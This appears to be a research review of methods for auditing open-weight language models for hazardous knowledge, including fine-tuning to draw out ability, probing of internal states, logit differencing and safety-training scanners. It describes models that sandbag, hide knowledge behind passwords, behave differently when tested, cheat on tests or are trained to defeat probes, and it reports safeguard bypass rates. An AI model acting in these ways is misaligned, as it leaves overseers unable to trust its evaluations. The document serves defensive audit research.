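CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 without its refusal training, although anyone with the weights can remove it. OpenAI did test such a version of gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget of millions of dollars.

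The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles, giving it a command line and a browser. They blocked every website they could find that contained solutions to the puzzles, so that the hacking model could not look them up.

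On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored higher than the expert baseline of about 20%, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it was more capable. The fine-tuned model still could not match experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had made training data for that skill.

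One of the tests carefully compared the model with experts. PhD biologists wrote up 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, so the model could not have memorized them. For each protocol, they wrote three questions about what had gone wrong when someone made a particular mistake. Twelve other experts then answered one question per protocol, and the team used the 80th percentile of their scores as the standard to beat.

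Fine-tuning made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The original model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Without hints, no version completed any of the five simulated networks, and neither did o3, OpenAI's stronger closed model. Most failures came from poor time management and tool use. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set.

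The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell short of the company's "High" risk level in both areas. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The conclusion applied to one model in August 2025. Less than a year later, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a different simulated network.

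The study measures how capable someone could make the model, which is not quite the same as what the released weights contained. The biology training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so the model could have learned some of the facts during the test. This is a minor problem for a developer deciding whether to publish, because an attacker could use the same questions, but a serious one for an auditor checking whether unlearning worked, who needs the controls that relearning tests use.

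Wallace and colleagues also looked for an effect of data filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not cut those datasets. Halving a dataset is a mild filter because a model can still learn a fact from the copies that remain, so the result is only weak evidence about stricter filters.

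The team acknowledges that a determined attacker might get more out of the model. Training it further on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out could add knowledge that reinforcement learning would not. The comparison with other open-weight models is also uneven, because the team fine-tuned only its own model.

### What a low score leaves open

A low score may reflect the choice of test. Most of the biology tests for gpt-oss were harmless stand-ins for steps where an attacker might get stuck, and the overall estimate of K3's hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. A low score may also reflect too few attempts. If a model completes an attack one time in ten, all three attempts in a three-attempt test will fail 73% of the time. A tester needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

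The wording of a prompt can change a model's score. CAISI used a custom prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. Someone testing for hazardous knowledge is unlikely to get the developer's advice on how to prompt for the best answers.

A model may also fail to produce something it has learned. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this in OLMo 2, whose training data are public, using questions about subjects that appeared exactly once in the data. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal states scored 84% on these facts, while the model's own answers scored 54%. This suggests that answers alone underestimate what a model has learned, although the gap was smaller in larger models. The two scores measure different things, so the 30-point gap is not the share of facts that the model failed to express.

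Refusals cause similar errors, because a tester who counts them as wrong answers will mistake unwillingness for ignorance. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during ten exploit-building tasks, which allowed up to 300 turns and didn't state a malicious purpose. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes declined to analyse compiled software, but that trying again was enough. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time.

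Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to spot. It can be detected when a model scores far below chance. On 100 four-option questions, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so a model that gets only ten right almost certainly knows many of the answers it is avoiding. But a model that aimed for 25 would appear not to know the answers. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which auditors received five models, two of which had been trained to underperform on certain tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

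A model might also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Test prompts are often easy to tell from real use, since few real users ask multiple-choice questions about toxins or provide a network with no defenders. Researchers imitate this behavior by training models to answer correctly only when a password is present. Testing these models shows what an auditor would see if a model behaved this way, but not how often released models do. Kocher and colleagues cite a 2026 update to Petri, an automated auditing tool, that was partly meant to make models less aware of being evaluated.

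Scores can also be too high. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 violated instructions in a separate set of Irregular's tests. Marking only the final answer would credit such a model with knowledge or skill it had not used.

### Reading which answer a model recognizes

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for knowledge that the model's answers do not reveal. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a technique from criminal investigation, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger bodily response to the true one. The method, Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), is a form of activation probing that gives the model a multiple-choice question and reads its internal state *x* at the last token of each option.

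PIR needs to know what recognition looks like in a given model. It takes questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and calculates

*w* = average over questions of (*x*_correct − average *x*_wrong)

For a new question, option *j* gets the score *r*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ · *w*, and the option with the highest score is the one the model appears to recognize. Ten known questions were enough to find a direction *w* that worked. To detect concealment, PIR then compares the highest score with that of the option the model chose:

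*D* = max *r*ⱼ − *r*_chosen

Suppose the four options score 0.2, 1.4, 0.1 and 0.3. *D* is 0 if the model chooses the second option and 1.3 if it chooses the third. The higher value suggests that the model recognized the second option and avoided it. A model without the relevant knowledge might produce scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and *D* would be at most 0.2 whichever option it chose.

The table shows how often PIR identified the correct option, compared with 25% for guessing. The first row covers eight models from five families, and the other rows cover versions of Gemma 2 9B. The last column gives the rate on questions the model did not know.

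| Condition | Concealed or erased answers | Unknown answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tells the model to answer wrongly | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| Training to underperform without a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Password lock | 93% | about 30% |
| Circuit breaking | 90% | about 30% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 39% | 35% |

The model also seems to use this direction when it answers. Adding *w* to the internal state at a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

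These rates are for identifying the right answer, which is easier than detecting that a model is hiding it. For telling hidden answers from unknown ones in the model trained to underperform, Dingeto reports an AUROC of 0.72, which means the detector ranks a random pair of one hidden and one unknown answer in the wrong order 28% of the time. A detector that used only the model's outputs scored 0.65. The corresponding scores were 0.89 and 0.85 on the password-locked model, and 0.85 and 0.86 on the circuit-broken one. Reading the internal states helped least where the model's wrong answers were already hesitant. As a model hides its knowledge more confidently, the output-based detector falls towards chance, while PIR continues to work.

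PIR provides weaker evidence when it finds nothing than when it finds something. Dingeto treats knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back, and accepts that fine-tuning may still do so. By that standard, RMU erases knowledge, even though Deeb and Roger's relearning tests recovered most of it. RMU scrambles the same internal states that PIR reads, so PIR would find little whether or not the facts were still in the weights.

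PIR can show that a model is able to answer a question that it does not answer. If the probe finds nothing, this shows only that the model cannot answer before any retraining.

The method also relies on nobody having trained the model to defeat it. When Dingeto did so, recognition fell to the level of unknown questions, while the model still answered 71% correctly when given its trigger. Flagging concealment also requires the base model. Every question needs a list of candidate answers, which a long laboratory procedure does not have. When Dingeto built the lists from the model's own attempts at general-knowledge questions, the AUROC was 0.78.

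### Perplexity, logits and a scanner for safety training

Other methods use the probabilities a model assigns to text. *Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* (2025) measured the perplexity of twelve open-weight models on the structures of 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic compounds. The toxic structures were more predictable for every model, and the difference was statistically significant. The study interprets this as a bias towards toxic compounds in the models' core knowledge.

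A simpler explanation is that people write more about toxic substances because they have to regulate them. The study classified compounds by an international hazard symbol that covers long-term harms such as cancer and also appears on common solvents such as toluene, so the toxic group is much broader than chemical weapons. A statistically significant difference can also be too small to separate the two groups reliably. With 1,000 compounds in each group, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations would be significant but would give an AUROC of only about 0.52. Predicting the next symbol in a compound's structure also requires no knowledge of how to make the compound or what it does to the body.

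Diff Mining asks what fine-tuning added. It runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same ordinary text and compares their logits, the raw scores that each gives to every possible next token. For a token *v* after a text *x*, the difference is

Δ_v(*x*) = logit_fine-tuned(*v* | *x*) − logit_base(*v* | *x*)

At each position, the method records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most from one model to the other, then lists the tokens recorded most often. About 1,000 texts of 30 tokens each are enough. The method needs no access to the weights, but both models must use the same tokenizer, the rule for splitting text into tokens.

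Kocher and colleagues tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. Its makers had then trained it to hide them. "Kotlin", a programming language involved in one of the habits, ranked fifth on the list, and "chocolate" ranked eighth. The list pointed to at least a third of the habits. Some of the other habits showed up only when different text was used. Spanish passages, for example, produced colour words, which matched a habit that affected answers in Spanish.

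The method misses up to two-thirds of the model's habits, and the experiment gives no false positive rate. Some matches are loose, such as counting "Tech" as a match for a habit of urging users to follow technological progress. Comparing the same list with 52 invented habits would show how many matches to expect by chance.

The test closest to detecting added knowledge used a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes and commenting code. Kocher and colleagues grouped the raised tokens that tended to rise together. One group contained "Cake", "culinary" and the Chinese word for baking, and another was mostly about code. A third contained capitalized fragments from the headings of the training documents. An auditor could probably recognize a fine-tune on virology the same way, but wouldn't learn whether the model had absorbed any dangerous facts. The method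 also misses whatever the base model already knew, because that cancels out, as it does when subtracting weights.

Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) presents a tool that checks in 10 to 40 seconds whether a model still has its safety training, not whether it has hazardous knowledge. The tool runs pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through the model and measures how far apart the internal states are. This is activation probing, even though the model writes no answer and Google describes the check as working "without sending a single prompt". The separation, in standard deviations, was as follows:

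| Model type | Separation | Scanner's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 3.8–8.4 | Pass |
| Refusals removed by editing the weights | 3.3 | Warning |
| Fine-tuned to be "uncensored" | 1.1–1.3 | Critical |
| Base model with no safety training | 0.69 | No safety structure |

The validation covered only 14 model configurations, which is too few to establish an error rate. The edited models are also close to the bottom of the normal range, so a safely trained model of an unfamiliar type could easily fall below them. A second mode, which compares a model with a trusted copy, should be better at finding small changes.

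The scanner does not measure hazardous knowledge. A model with extensive weapons knowledge could pass because it refuses reliably, and a model without any hazardous knowledge could fail if it was trained on filtered data and never taught to refuse. An auditor can still infer from a failed scan that refusals are less likely to interfere with behavioural tests.

### Matching methods to audit questions

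In the table, a positive result is a sign that the knowledge is present, that fine-tuning added it, or that it survived unlearning. The last row is about safety training.

| Audit question | Method | Access needed | Does the model run? | Largest model tested | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Questions and long tasks | Prompts and outputs | Yes | Kimi K3, about 2.8 trillion parameters | The model can produce or use the knowledge | These prompts did not draw it out |
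| Present | Fine-tuning to draw out ability | Weights, training data and computing power | Yes | gpt-oss-120b, about 120 billion | Others could reach this ability with similar training | This training was not enough |
| Present or survived | PIR | Internal states and candidate answers | Yes | phi-4 or larger, at least 14 billion | The model recognizes the answer | Its internal states do not reveal the answer |
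| Present | Perplexity | Token probabilities | Yes | Twelve open-weight models | The text is familiar | This wording is unfamiliar |
| Present | Topic search | Weights | Not for the search itself | Bloom, 176 billion | The weights encode related vocabulary | Very little |
| Added | Word lists from the weight difference | Weights of both models | No, with the logit lens | 4 billion | Fine-tuning changed weights linked to those words | The change may be weak, scattered or hidden |
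| Added | WeightWatch | Weights of both models, and text | Yes, after a static step | 8 billion | Some text activates a change from fine-tuning | The text tried did not activate one |
| Added | Diff Mining | Logits of both models | Yes | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Fine-tuning made related words likelier | Fine-tuning may still have covered the topic |
| Added | Classifiers on adapter weights | Adapters and labelled examples | No | At least 12 billion, an image generator | The adapter resembles known harmful ones | It does not resemble them |
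| Added | Gaussian probing | Adapters, base model and labelled examples | Yes, on noise | 12 billion, an image generator | The response resembles that of harmful adapters | It does not resemble them |
| Added | Language model reading weights | Weights, preferably with code | No | Under 1 billion | A lead for the auditor to check | Very little |
| Survived | Concept vectors | Weights before and after | No | 7 billion | Unlearning left that vector in place | The knowledge may be elsewhere |
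| Survived | Relearning tests | Weights, training data and a control | Yes | 14 billion | The weights still held the knowledge, if the control improves less | This training did not bring it back |
| Safety training missing | Google's scanner | Internal states on prompt pairs | Yes | 8 billion in Google's example | Refusals are probably weak | Safety training left its usual mark |

The models in the static tests are mostly much smaller than those in behavioural audits, with Bloom as the main exception.

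### Where static inspection still helps

Static inspection can help an auditor choose what to test. Behavioural tests and PIR depend on someone thinking of the right questions, whereas a word list derived from the difference between two models' weights may point to a subject nobody had suspected. Diff Mining is a strong alternative for an auditor who can run both models. It needs only about 60,000 tokens of text processed across the two models and has worked at 70 billion parameters. The word list is more useful when the models are too large to run. It may also help when a change shows up only after a trigger, since ordinary text might never reveal it.

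Static checks take much less computing time to screen uploads. Google's scanner takes 10 to 40 seconds per model, so it would need 12 to 46 days on one graphics processor to check 100,000 models. A check that reduces each adapter to a single number in under a second would finish in about 28 hours on an ordinary processor. The platform could then estimate how many the check misses by running behavioural tests on a random sample of the adapters that pass.

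When an output would be illegal to produce, as with some images, an auditor can use Gaussian probing or a classifier that needs only the weights, though the classifier was much less accurate. With language models, the usual concern is safety, because a successful test could give the auditor a working exploit or a usable protocol. PIR avoids this by having the model read answers instead of writing them, but someone still has to write the hazardous answers and keep them secure.
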